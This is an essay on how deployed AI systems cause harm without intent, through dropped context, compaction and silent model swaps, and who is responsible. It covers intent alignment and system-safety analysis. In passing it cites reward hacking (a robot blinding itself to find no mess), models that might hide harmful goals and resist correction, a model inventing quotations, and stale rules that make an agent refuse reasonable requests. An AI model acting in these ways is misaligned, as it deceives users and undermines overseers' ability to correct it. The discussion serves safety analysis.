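# Harm without intent in deployed AI systems, and who bears responsibility for it

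## How deployed AI systems are built, and how they can harm without anyone intending it

A chat assistant or coding agent consists of a trained model, which turns input text into output text, and a lot of ordinary software around it. That software determines what text the model receives, how much of its past interactions remains available, and which version of the model responds at a given time. These arrangements can harm people even when the model has no harmful goal and nobody who built the product wanted to hurt anyone.

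In an invented case, a woman asks a household assistant for a week of dinners and mentions that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, so her intake of leafy greens should stay steady. Much later in the same conversation, after a long exchange about recipes and shopping lists, she writes that her back aches from carrying the shopping and asks what she can take. The assistant suggests ibuprofen with food. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in someone on warfarin. The software had dropped the oldest messages to make room, so the text the model received no longer included her mention of warfarin. Nothing on her screen shows this, and the whole conversation is still there when she scrolls up.

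### The parts, and who controls them

A deployed AI system involves four parties: the developer trains the model, the product maker builds and sells a product based on it, the deployer puts that product into use in a particular setting, and the user talks to it. One organisation often fills several of these roles. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of incident reports for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI both develops and deploys. If OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, the insurer becomes the deployer and its customers become the users.

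The harness is the software between the user and the model. It assembles the model's input, runs its tools and manages its history. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) divides a harness into six components. The warfarin case involves the context manager, which determines what information enters the model's input, when, and in what form. People interact with the whole deployed system, which consists of the model, harness, instructions, memory, filters and interface.

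The developer controls the model. The product maker normally controls the harness, the interface and any store of notes about the user, and either may control the filters that screen inputs or outputs. Several parties write the instructions the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the input is assembled in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's server begins the input with a system message whose content OpenAI controls. The harness supplies definitions of the available tools and a set of instructions suited to the model in use. These are followed by a description of what the agent may access on the computer, any standing instructions from the user's settings, the current working folder and, last, the user's typed message.

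Developers and product makers have also become harder to tell apart. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company began in September 2026 to offer other firms a managed version of the Codex harness, in which OpenAI shortens long histories. A firm that builds on this service sells a product whose context manager belongs to OpenAI, the developer.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a harness matters when the model stays the same. The team ran one fixed model inside 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code, on the same 50 software-repair tasks, twice per release. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend. With so few tasks, chance probably accounts for part of that spread. The rise in token use is clearer. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task (a token is a word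 or a piece of one), and the latest used nearly 668,000. Every regression that the team traced to particular code changes had passed the project's automated checks. The team reports that users who notice such declines consistently blame the model.

### Why the model keeps nothing

A conversation does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Engineers describe calls to the model as stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the caller supplies it again as input.

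In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, a program sends Claude a 12-token greeting and Claude returns a greeting. The program then needs to send a question about language models. If it sent the question alone, the model would have no trace of the greetings, so it sends three messages, 30 tokens in all: its first greeting, Claude's reply and the new question. Anthropic also tells programmers that they may write earlier replies themselves and present them as Claude's.

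A chat product does the same on every turn:

1. The user types a line, and the product adds it to a stored transcript.
2. The product sends the transcript to the model, together with its instructions.
3. The model produces a reply from that text alone.
4. The product shows the reply and adds it to the transcript, ready for the next turn.

The system seems to remember the conversation only because the earlier text is sent to the model again. Similarly, products that recall a fact from last month save notes and insert them into later inputs. When a user gives an agent a task, the model outputs a request to run a command, and the harness runs it, appends the result and calls the model again. Bolin notes that this loop can repeat hundreds of times before the user gets an answer.

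Developers also offer to store the transcript for a product maker. In OpenAI's *Conversation state*, each request is still "independent and stateless", but a program can refer to an earlier response by an identifier and send only the new message. The model still processes the old text again, and OpenAI bills for it as input. How long stored text lasts is somebody's choice. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, while in a trial feature from Anthropic, a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. There can be good reasons to keep little. For example, Codex does not use OpenAI's stored history, partly so that it can serve customers who have opted out of data retention.

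### When the conversation outgrows the window

A product can keep resending everything only while it fits in the model's context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, instructions, tool definitions, messages, documents and the reply itself all count towards this limit. Current Claude models have windows of 1,000,000 or 200,000 tokens. If the input alone exceeds the window, Anthropic's service returns an error instead of an answer, so the product has to shorten the input to continue.

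Suppose a model's context window holds 10,000 tokens and fixed instructions use 1,000 of them. Each exchange uses 500, 100 for the user's message and 400 for the reply. After *n* exchanges the total is 1,000 + 500*n*, so eighteen exchanges fill the window. The woman mentioned warfarin in exchange 1 and asks about her back in exchange 19, when the full history would need 10,500 tokens.

Truncation means cutting earlier text so that the rest fits. Dropping exchange 1 frees the 500 tokens required, and the conversation continues.

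Compaction replaces earlier text with a shorter summary. Suppose the harness does this once the total passes 8,000 tokens, 80% of the context window, which happens in exchange 15. It keeps exchanges 14 and 15 word for word and replaces the first 13, which total 6,500 tokens, with a 600-token summary.

| Input to the model in exchange 19 | Under truncation | Under compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
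| Summary | none | 600 tokens, for exchanges 1–13 |
| Earlier exchanges, word for word | 8,500 tokens (2–18) | 2,500 tokens (14–18) |
| The question about her back | 100 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Total | 9,600 tokens | 4,200 tokens |
| The line about warfarin | absent | present only if the summary includes it |

The summary has to be written before the user asks the question about the back, which makes it hard to know what to keep. A summary of thirteen exchanges about food might read: dinners for two, thirty minutes at most, no mushrooms, keep leafy greens steady. That is a good account of the task so far, but it leaves out the warfarin, which was the reason for keeping leafy greens steady.

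A bigger window postpones all this. A million-token window would hold 1,998 exchanges of the same size, more than most people will ever type in one conversation, but documents and tool results take up far more room than chat. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's notes on a company's in-house system, describes a window of 1,047,576 tokens that could still fill up. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the input grows, so a line can be inside the window and still have no effect on the answer.

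Product makers can choose how to remove text as the window fills. The in-house system just mentioned at first discarded the oldest tool results, which worked poorly. It now compacts the text when the window is 80% full and saves the original as a file that the agent can search for lost details. OpenAI's automatic truncation setting drops items from the beginning of the conversation once the input exceeds the window. In a post on the company's forum, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a programmer reported that it was cutting inputs at about 75,000 tokens, far below the limit. This is one person's complaint, but if it is correct, even a product maker who had read the rule carefully would have been wrong about when text is dropped.

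Control over the summary varies too. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a scheme in which Claude writes the summary, and the product maker can keep recent turns intact or supply a different summarising instruction. Anthropic recommends changing the instruction when the default summary "drops something a later turn needs", so it knows that such losses happen. OpenAI returns the compacted history as an encrypted item "not intended to be human-interpretable", so a product maker who uses it cannot check whether it still mentions the warfarin.

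*Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) reports an experiment close to the invented case. It concerns assistants that run on a personal device with little memory and therefore compress the model's cache, its stored working for earlier text. With the full cache, the assistant recalled a user's allergy 97% of the time. Under every compression method tested, it did so at most 1% of the time. In 99% of the failures, however, the assistant asked the user for the fact again instead of inventing a drug, which is a much milder failure than confident bad advice.

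### One name, different models

The model that processes the transcript can also change, even if the transcript stays complete. A version swap replaces the model or settings behind a product that people already use. OpenAI lets programmers request the latest model available in ChatGPT under the name "chat-latest", and its changelog lists new models behind that name on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. A program that sent the same request to "chat-latest" on 6 October and 8 October reached two different models. In the warfarin case, a replacement model could receive the crucial line but give it less weight than the previous model did.

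OpenAI announces these changes and recommends other models for finished products. The product maker chooses when to switch models, but only within limits set by the developer, which eventually retires old ones. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months' notice for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster.

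A silent update is a change that materially affects a system's behaviour and is not publicly disclosed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The method detects small shifts in a model's output probabilities, so some of these changes may not have been noticeable to users. Two providers that the researchers asked would not give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

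*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how strongly xAI's Grok 4 validated a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the public website, the scores ranged from 10 to 92 in October 2025. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, with no documented version change. Through the API, the average score was 24.8 both times. The most likely explanation is that someone changed the website's instructions or settings, not the model, but xAI published nothing that would confirm or rule this out. As *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, the system named in a company's compliance documents may therefore not be the one people are using.

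### What counts as harm without intent

A deployed AI system causes harm without intent when the harm was neither a goal of the model nor a purpose of its makers, even if someone foresaw it. A case can meet one of these conditions without the other. The warfarin case meets both, because the model gave sensible advice for the person described in its input, and whoever set the truncation rule wanted long conversations to keep working.

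An app built to produce fake sexual images of real people falls outside the category of harm without intent because its makers designed it for a harmful use, even if its model has no goal of its own. A model that deceived its overseers to pursue a harmful goal of its own would also fall outside it, even if its makers meant well. Misuse is excluded too, because a fraudster who gets a chatbot to write phishing emails intends the harm. People disagree about whether present models have goals in any full sense, but for this definition it matters only whether such a goal explains the harm.

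A product maker can foresee a harm without intending it. It may know that, over millions of conversations, some medical facts will drop out of the model's context window, and wish that they would not. That knowledge still bears heavily on blame.

Incident reports help show where unintended harm fits among other kinds of harm. Hoffmann studied cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 incidents, and found six mechanisms by which AI causes harm.

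| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Who means harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The system does the harmful thing its makers built it for | Developer, usually also the user | Apps that fake sexual images |
| Misuse | Someone turns a system to harm against its developer's wishes | User | Criminals who wrote malware with ChatGPT |
| Attack | Someone breaks into or subverts the system | Attacker | Prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards |
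| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions, degrades or shows bias | Nobody | An Arkansas algorithm that wrongly calculated disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failure of human oversight | People who should catch a problem do not | Nobody | Reviewers who invalidated English tests after software had flagged 97% of them |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in a setting it does not suit | Nobody | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff erratic hours |

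The warfarin case fits two of these rows about equally well. The assistant as a whole gave dangerous advice, which makes it an AI failure. But no individual part malfunctioned. The harness cut the oldest text, as its rule required, and the model answered the question it received. That looks more like integration harm, because the harness applied a general rule for saving space to a conversation where the oldest line mattered most.

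Hoffmann classifies harm as intentional or unintentional based on the intent of developers, deployers, users and attackers. The scheme has no category for a model with aims of its own. Harm from such a model would presumably count as an AI failure, since neither developer nor user expected the behaviour, so "unintentional" harm would include harm that results from a model's own aims. Hoffmann also treats intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm in the middle.

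In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. This is decent evidence that much of the recorded harm from AI is unintended. It doesn't show how often dropped text or swapped models are the cause, because the sample also includes other kinds of incidents, such as those involving faulty facial recognition or driver assistance. The database also depends on journalists, who are unlikely to notice a forgotten prescription. Hoffmann assumed that makers had meant no harm unless there was evidence to the contrary, which raises the share of harm counted as unintentional.

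People disagree about whether theories of alignment that centre on a model's goals miss harms of this kind, and about who is responsible for the harms. Critics of those theories hold that safety belongs to the whole deployed system, so studying the model's goals will not reveal the fault. Defenders reply that the theories already cover these harms as mistakes by an AI that has intent alignment, meaning that it is trying to do what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants. The second dispute is over how to divide responsibility among developer, product maker, deployer and user. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap, in which blame seems due but no one meets the conditions for it. Others see ordinary negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable firm would have taken. Advocates of strict liability would have the product maker pay whether or not it was at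 fault. Others assign responsibility according to control and knowledge, and in the warfarin case they would hold responsible whoever set the truncation rule and whoever could have told the woman that it existed.

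## The view that goal-centred alignment already has a place for these harms

Researchers who define alignment by an AI's goals can accept every fact of the warfarin case. They count the bad advice as a mistake, and they deliberately distinguish mistakes from bad motives. Critics therefore can't call the distinction an oversight, though they can still argue that it was unwise.

### What intent alignment leaves out

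The alignment researcher Paul Christiano states the position most clearly in a short post, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property intent alignment. His example of a stereotypical failure was an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing.

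Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries their hardest to do what the person they work for wants. Such an assistant may still misunderstand an instruction, or fail to see that an action has a bad side effect. For Christiano, calling the assistant aligned is a statement "about the motives of the assistant, not about their knowledge or ability". Learning more about the person they work for would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

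Suppose A believes that H likes apples and buys some, but H prefers oranges. The claim that A is trying to do what H wants has two readings. On the *de re* reading it is false, because H does not want the particular thing A is trying to do. On the *de dicto* reading it is true, because A is trying to do whatever H wants but is mistaken about what that is. Christiano means the *de dicto* reading, so he counts A as aligned. Likewise, in the warfarin case, the model aimed to relieve the woman's pain safely but recommended something she would have refused had she known the risk.

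Christiano accepts that a broader definition would also be defensible, but he likes it less because it includes many subproblems that are "much less urgent" and probably need "totally different techniques".

Using "misalignment" narrowly also has practical advantages. A forum comment, *Is every undesired behavior an AI system exhibits “misalignment”?*, describes an invented accident with a navigation app. The company makes four changes to the app, and most users like each of them in tests. Then there are seven collisions on an icy road near a ski resort. For each collision, the app can divert 400 vehicles an hour onto a county road that can carry only 400 an hour in total, so it allows seven times the road's capacity. This causes a 14-mile traffic jam that strands hundreds of people in the snow overnight. An engineer who hears that the app was "misaligned" doesn't learn what the fault was,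 which is that nobody monitored the total diverted traffic.

The definition works less well when A is the whole deployed system. A model can perhaps try to help someone, but the system also includes parts, such as a truncation rule, that do not try to do anything. Christiano admits that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to AI, and that asking about alignment may be meaningless if an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with H. An assistant that has lost what its user told it an hour ago has a milder form of that problem. The definition is therefore clear when applied to the model in the warfarin case, but much less so when applied to the product the woman was using.

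### Accidents from poor design

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper that Christiano co-wrote, covers such cases better. It defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may come from "poor design of real-world AI systems", which easily includes the warfarin case. Its introduction gives a narrower definition, limiting accidents to wrong objectives, carelessness about the learning process and other implementation errors related to machine learning. A rule for cutting old messages is ordinary software, so the narrower definition covers it only if read loosely.

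The paper sets out five research problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because its objective mentions only cleaning.
- Reward hacking: it switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess.
- Scalable oversight: it has to tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone, though it can't keep asking people.
- Safe exploration: it tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
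- Distributional shift: it uses habits learned in offices on a factory floor.

None of these concerns information that a system received and then lost. The closest match is the category containing the last two problems, in which the objective is right and the system would behave well if it had "perfect beliefs". The assistant in the warfarin case fits that description. But Amodei and colleagues attribute the bad decisions in this category to poor training data or an insufficiently expressive model, whereas the assistant's belief was wrong because software had removed a sentence while the product was running. Their definition of an accident therefore includes the case, but their research programme does not address it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems with real deployments, to look for aspects that existing frameworks did not adequately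 address.

### Division of labour

Christiano's remark about techniques suggests an argument for leaving these harms to other people:

1. Getting an AI to try to do what people want is a different problem from giving it the information it needs to succeed, and the two need different techniques.
2. People make more progress on such problems by working on them separately.
3. Engineers who build harnesses already know how to store, shorten and label text.
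4. So alignment researchers should leave dropped text and swapped models to those engineers.

OpenAI divides its own work in a similar way. Its public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", and that memory, monitoring and other layers matter too.

The argument is reasonable, but leaving a harm to others is safe only if they are working on it, and the evidence that they are is mixed. Anthropic warns product makers about summaries that lose information, but product makers can't check OpenAI's summaries because they are encrypted. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) acknowledges that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations and that the user "may not be aware of this truncation". This remark is background in the definition of a user, not an instruction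 to the model or a task for anyone else.

Testing can have the same gap. OpenAI has published test scenarios designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Because the Spec describes the model, a model could do well on these tests and still be used in a product that drops the line about warfarin.

In the 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues also considered making each system's designer responsible for its side effects. They thought a general solution was worth looking for instead, because side effects are similar across very different tasks. Products as different as dinner planners and software repair tools also lose context in similar ways.

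Defenders can reply that work nobody has taken on should be assigned to someone, and that broadening the meaning of "alignment" does not assign it. They seem right about the word, but their reply does not help with harms that arise from the interaction between a model and its harness, because neither the model team nor the harness team can see such a fault by examining only its own part. System safety engineers regard such interactions as the usual source of accidents.

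### Priority

Christiano calls the excluded problems less urgent without explaining why in the post. Anthropic's reasons for putting human oversight first help to fill in the argument. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document that sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, note that training is far from perfect. A model could turn out to have harmful values, and people need to be able to find and correct them before the damage spreads. The argument then runs:

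1. People can notice a fault in a product and repair it, and the product will not resist.
2. A capable AI with bad goals may hide them or resist correction, and the damage may be permanent.
3. Problems that people may not get a second chance to fix should come first.
4. So work on goals should come before work on product faults.

Two real cases support the first premise. In both, OpenAI reversed a change without any resistance from the software. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 at two settings on 10 January 2026 and unintentionally shortened it at a third, which it restored on 4 February. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content after an update to its o4-mini model, and the company withdrew the update within a week of its release.

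However, harm of this kind can continue for a long time because nobody is looking for its cause. The accidental change in January lasted 25 days, and anyone who used that setting in the meantime would have seen ordinary-looking answers. The fault in the warfarin case would be even harder to notice, because the woman sees nothing wrong and a doctor who treats her for bleeding has no reason to ask about a context window. In the invented traffic jam, the county road has no mobile reception, so the app cannot detect the jam and keeps sending cars into it.

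Defenders can answer that this is still the easier problem, because a product maker who keeps logs can find out exactly what text the model received, and the harness will not falsify the logs. With a deceptive model, the evidence might be misleading. This is a good reply, and the comparison between the two kinds of problem still holds.

The argument gives people who could work on either problem a reason to start with deceptive AI, but it doesn't show that product faults are minor. These faults become more dangerous as AI systems act more on their own. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only make recommendations can do fairly limited harm, while systems that control things directly can do damage that people cannot always correct. Many harnesses now let a model run commands and delete files, so a dropped instruction can cause permanent damage even when the rule that dropped it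 is easy to fix. Most of the engineers who could fix it were never going to work on deceptive AI, so having them start now would take little effort away from that work.

### What developers already ask of their models

A further defence is that a good enough model could make up for faults in the product. Developers have trained models to do this to some extent, and their documents on model behaviour cover much more than goals.

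OpenAI's October 2025 Spec lists three kinds of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. Its idea of misaligned goals is broader than Christiano's. It includes the case of an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files, which Christiano would count as an aligned assistant making a mistake. Execution errors include giving the wrong dose of a medicine. To limit such errors, OpenAI wants the assistant to express uncertainty and control side effects.

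Under the Spec, an agent should also stay within limits it has agreed with the user, avoid irreversible actions where possible, and consider making a backup before taking one. In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The approved response shows the user a list of the newsletters first and offers to archive the old emails instead of deleting them.

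According to the document's release notes, OpenAI added a section in October 2025 on supporting people's ties to the real world. It discourages language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI added another section, called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Anthropic's constitution comes even closer to covering the warfarin case. Askell and colleagues attribute most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom needed to turn good values into good actions. The limited knowledge can be about "the context in which they're being deployed". They also ask Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as the immediate request. For example, if someone says their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

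So the developers recognise harms that come from missing knowledge. But both documents mostly describe what the model should do about these harms, and a model can act only on the text it receives.

### Could a good model make up for missing text?

The argument from compensation can be put like this:

1. A well-aligned model wants to avoid harming its user, and knows that it may lack important facts.
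2. A capable model can tell when a missing fact would matter.
3. Such a model will ask before giving risky advice, and avoid actions that it cannot undo.
4. So better-aligned and more capable models will prevent most of the harm that dropped text would otherwise cause.

One objection is that a model cannot notice missing text if its removal left no trace. Sometimes the remaining text contains a clue, as when the oldest surviving message is "swap Tuesday's dinner for fish" and something must have come before it. But if the harness removes whole exchanges and the rest reads naturally, the conversation looks complete to the model. OpenAI notes that the assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction.

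Defenders can reply that the model does not need to notice the loss. A pharmacist asks every customer about other medicines before recommending a painkiller, and a model could do the same. OpenAI gives limited context as one reason for writing specific rules. Experiments also offer some support, since the assistants that lost the record of a user's allergy when their memory was compressed nearly always asked about it again.

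How much protection this gives depends on when a model should ask. Christiano says that an aligned AI would weigh how important the decision is, how confident it is, and how annoying the question would be. In a simple version, the model should ask when *pL* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the user has a relevant fact the model cannot see, *L* is the harm of answering without it, and *c* is the inconvenience of asking.

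In an invented example, the unit is the annoyance of one unnecessary question, so *c* = 1. If 2% of people who ask about back pain take a drug that makes ibuprofen dangerous, and a serious bleed is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary question, then *pL* = 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. This is greater than *c*, so the model should ask everybody. Asking keeps the woman safe even though the model does not detect that it lost anything.

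Suppose a user tells an office assistant never to email one particular client, because of a legal dispute. The harness later drops that message, and the user asks the assistant to send all clients a holiday greeting. Perhaps one user in 1,000 has a restriction like this, and breaking it is 200 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question. Then *pL* = 0.001 × 200 = 0.2, which is less than the harm of 1 from asking, so the model should send the emails without asking. But the expected harm for this user is 200, because the restriction does exist.

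A careful model can therefore protect people against common dangers, but not against rare ones that only the user could have told it about. This limit is serious because people often mention a fact because nobody would guess it. Greater intelligence helps only a little, since the model in the second example is already reasoning correctly from the information it has. Christiano also expects an aligned AI to sometimes misjudge when to ask.

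Avoiding irreversible actions works better, because the model doesn't have to identify the missing fact. An assistant that archives emails instead of deleting them protects the user from many forgotten instructions at once. This helps less with advice, where the user takes the irreversible step by swallowing the tablet. It doesn't help with the holiday greeting, because nobody can unsend an email that a client has read.

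Defenders can also reply that the harness could notify the model when earlier messages are missing, which would raise the model's estimate of *p* and make it ask more often. OpenAI also wants an agent's agreed limits stored as a structured record, with fields such as permitted tools and maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce them. If the harness supplied this record on every call, truncating the conversation would not remove it. Both ideas are good and would probably take little work, but they depend on someone changing the harness, so they don't show that a better model would be enough.

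### If models already mean well

Some writers on alignment research forums now argue that intent alignment is largely being achieved. They point out that further training has made models better at following their developers' intentions, that it is hard to make a model dishonest by prompting alone, and that the reasoning that models write out before answering has mostly looked honest. Critics respond with cases in which a model invented quotations from a document it could not read, and invented more when the user insisted on real ones. To the critics, the model does not seem to be really trying to do what the user wants. Others call this hallucination, which would make it a failure of ability rather than intent. Intent alignment depends on this distinction, so people can read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model is aligned.

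If the optimists are right and bad goals are becoming rare, the argument from priority becomes much weaker. Product faults came second in that argument because bad goals were more dangerous and harder to correct. Dropped text and version swaps should then get higher priority, along with misuse. A defender could still keep the old order by arguing that good behaviour in present models is poor evidence about much more capable ones.

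It would also become easier to test how far compensation works. If models mean well and people still come to harm because a harness dropped their instructions, then good intentions are not enough, and preventing the harm would take greater capability or a better harness. One optimist's list of what to work on next includes factory farming, the welfare of digital minds and bioterrorism, but not lost context or version swaps. This is only one person's list, but it is consistent with the worry that alignment researchers have left these harms to others without checking that anyone is working on them.

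## The view that safety belongs to the whole system

Engineers who work on aircraft and chemical plants have long dealt with accidents, and they rarely judge the safety of a component by itself. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this approach "downstream" and contrast it with the "upstream" approach of most safety work on advanced AI. Safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers who study large models typically ask questions that go beyond any one use, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. On the downstream view, nobody can say whether the model in the warfarin case was safe without knowing what software surrounded it.

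### Models that lack the facts

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply this view to language models. They argue that, with a few exceptions, people cannot settle safety questions by looking at a model alone. Their main example is a phishing email, which may simply urge someone to open an attachment before a deadline. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never receives it, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails too.

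Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies to accidents "though less strongly". They also set aside the harm people suffer from relying on flawed medical advice, where they think studying models makes sense, so it would be a stretch to cite them as if they had the warfarin case in mind. But their reasoning still applies, because in both cases the model lacks a fact it needs. A phisher hides that fact deliberately, whereas the household assistant's own software removed it and the product maker would gladly put it back. That should make harm without intent easier to prevent at the level of the system than misuse.

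A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept most of this. They say aligning models is not useless, and they want models to refuse requests for images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful however they are used. The remaining dispute is about how much to expect from work on the model, which depends on what an examination of the whole system would find.

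### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control, in which nothing in the system kept its behaviour within safe limits. This can happen even if every part meets its specification. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its legs jolted as they unfolded, and the software treated the jolt as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres above the ground. The legs moved as designed, and the software followed its written requirements.

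An investigator looking for a broken part would have found none. In teaching slides on Leveson's approach, Thomas (2024) warns that analysing how parts fail doesn't help engineers find functions that are missing or "unsafe as designed".

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that two properties together make serious accidents inevitable in some technologies. One is complex interaction, where small faults combine in ways operators can't foresee. The other is tight coupling, where each step triggers the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more interactions. A chat assistant has complex interactions but fairly loose coupling, since the user reads the advice before acting on it. An agent that runs hundreds of commands without a pause is much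 more tightly coupled. Leveson's method assumes, more hopefully, that engineers can find many of the dangerous interactions in advance.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents directs attention to the last step before the harm: the person who misused the system, or the system that misbehaved. They add structural risks, which arise from the way a technology changes people's situations and incentives. Their examples are large in scale, such as AI's effects on nuclear deterrence, but the same kind of risk can arise on a smaller scale. Because firms pay for input text, one that compacts early can undercut one that keeps the full history. Each firm's decision may be reasonable, yet users across the market could lose instructions without anyone having decided that they should.

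### A hazard analysis of one assistant

Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The standard manual is the *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and Thomas (2018). Thomas (2020) divides the method into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios.

In an invented case, a public swimming pool uses an AI agent to run its pumps and order its supplies. One morning the caretaker tells the agent not to start the small pool's pump until further notice, because the drain cover is off. A running pump can trap a swimmer against an open drain. The agent then works on chlorine orders and the staff rota, and at noon the harness compacts the session, using a separate call to the same model to write the summary. The summary describes the orders and the rota accurately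 but leaves out the caretaker's rule. At three o'clock an instructor asks the agent to get the small pool ready for a lesson, and it starts the pump.

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst begins with the losses to prevent, such as the death or injury of a swimmer. The handbook says, in advice that Eclipse reproduces in its software documentation, that a loss should not mention a component or a cause, so "the summariser deletes a rule" is not a loss. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions around it. Here the hazard is the pump running while the drain is uncovered, and the worst condition is a child in the water. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the pump must not run while the drain is uncovered.

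**Control structure.** Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. VTT, the Finnish research centre, describes this as a hierarchy of connected control loops, with the most powerful elements near the top. At the pool, the caretaker and the instructor command the agent, the agent commands an electronic controller, and the controller runs the pump. The pump sends back its speed and pressure, but no sensor reports whether the drain is covered. The agent's only information about the cover is the caretaker's message, which the summariser can remove. The diagram therefore shows that the summariser controls the agent's information about a danger to swimmers, whereas an ordinary software diagram might show it as a way to save space.

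**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could create a hazard.

| How the action could be unsafe | Start the pump | Replace the session's history with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| It happens when it should not | The agent starts the pump while the drain is uncovered | The harness discards a rule that is still in force, and the summary omits it |
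| It does not happen when it should | The water stays unfiltered before a lesson | The session outgrows the context window, and the agent can't send any command, even to stop the pump |
| It happens at the wrong time | The agent starts the pump before the caretaker has finished the repair | The harness compacts while the caretaker is halfway through a list of rules |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The pump keeps running after the caretaker lifts the cover | The summary reaches its length limit before it gets to the rules |

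Finally, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe action could come about. In this case, nobody instructed the summariser to keep standing rules. The pump controller executes any start command from the agent. The caretaker can still see the morning's message on the screen, and so assumes the agent can too. The instructor never knew about the rule.

Each of these explanations suggests a repair. The harness could keep rules in a separate list that compaction does not touch, and block the start command while a rule forbids it. The screen could show the caretaker which rules are in force. Or the caretaker could cut the pump's power and padlock the switch, as maintenance workers do with dangerous machines. The padlock works regardless of the agent's information or goals. The list of rules is more convenient but has the weakness that Perrow would expect. If people forget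 to remove old rules, the agent will keep refusing reasonable requests, and staff will learn to override it.

### What a test of the model would miss

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the question in a safety evaluation is essentially, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Suppose testers evaluate the pool's model this way. They give it the caretaker's rule and the instructor's request, and it leaves the pump off. Then they give it the noon summary and the same request, and it starts the pump, which is right given that input. They also find that its summaries are accurate and help it finish its work. The model passes every test even though the pool is still dangerous.

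When the summary is the weakest part of the system, making the model more obedient can't do much to prevent wrong starts. Let *r* be the probability that the summary keeps the rule, and *q* the probability that the model follows the rule when the summary keeps it. If the model always starts the pump when the rule is missing, the probability of a wrong start is 1 − *rq*. With invented values of *r* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.99, this is about 6%. A model that always followed the rule when it was present would only reduce this to 5%. Adding a separate block on the start command that worked 99% of the time would instead reduce it to about 0.06%, assuming that the block fails independently of the summary.

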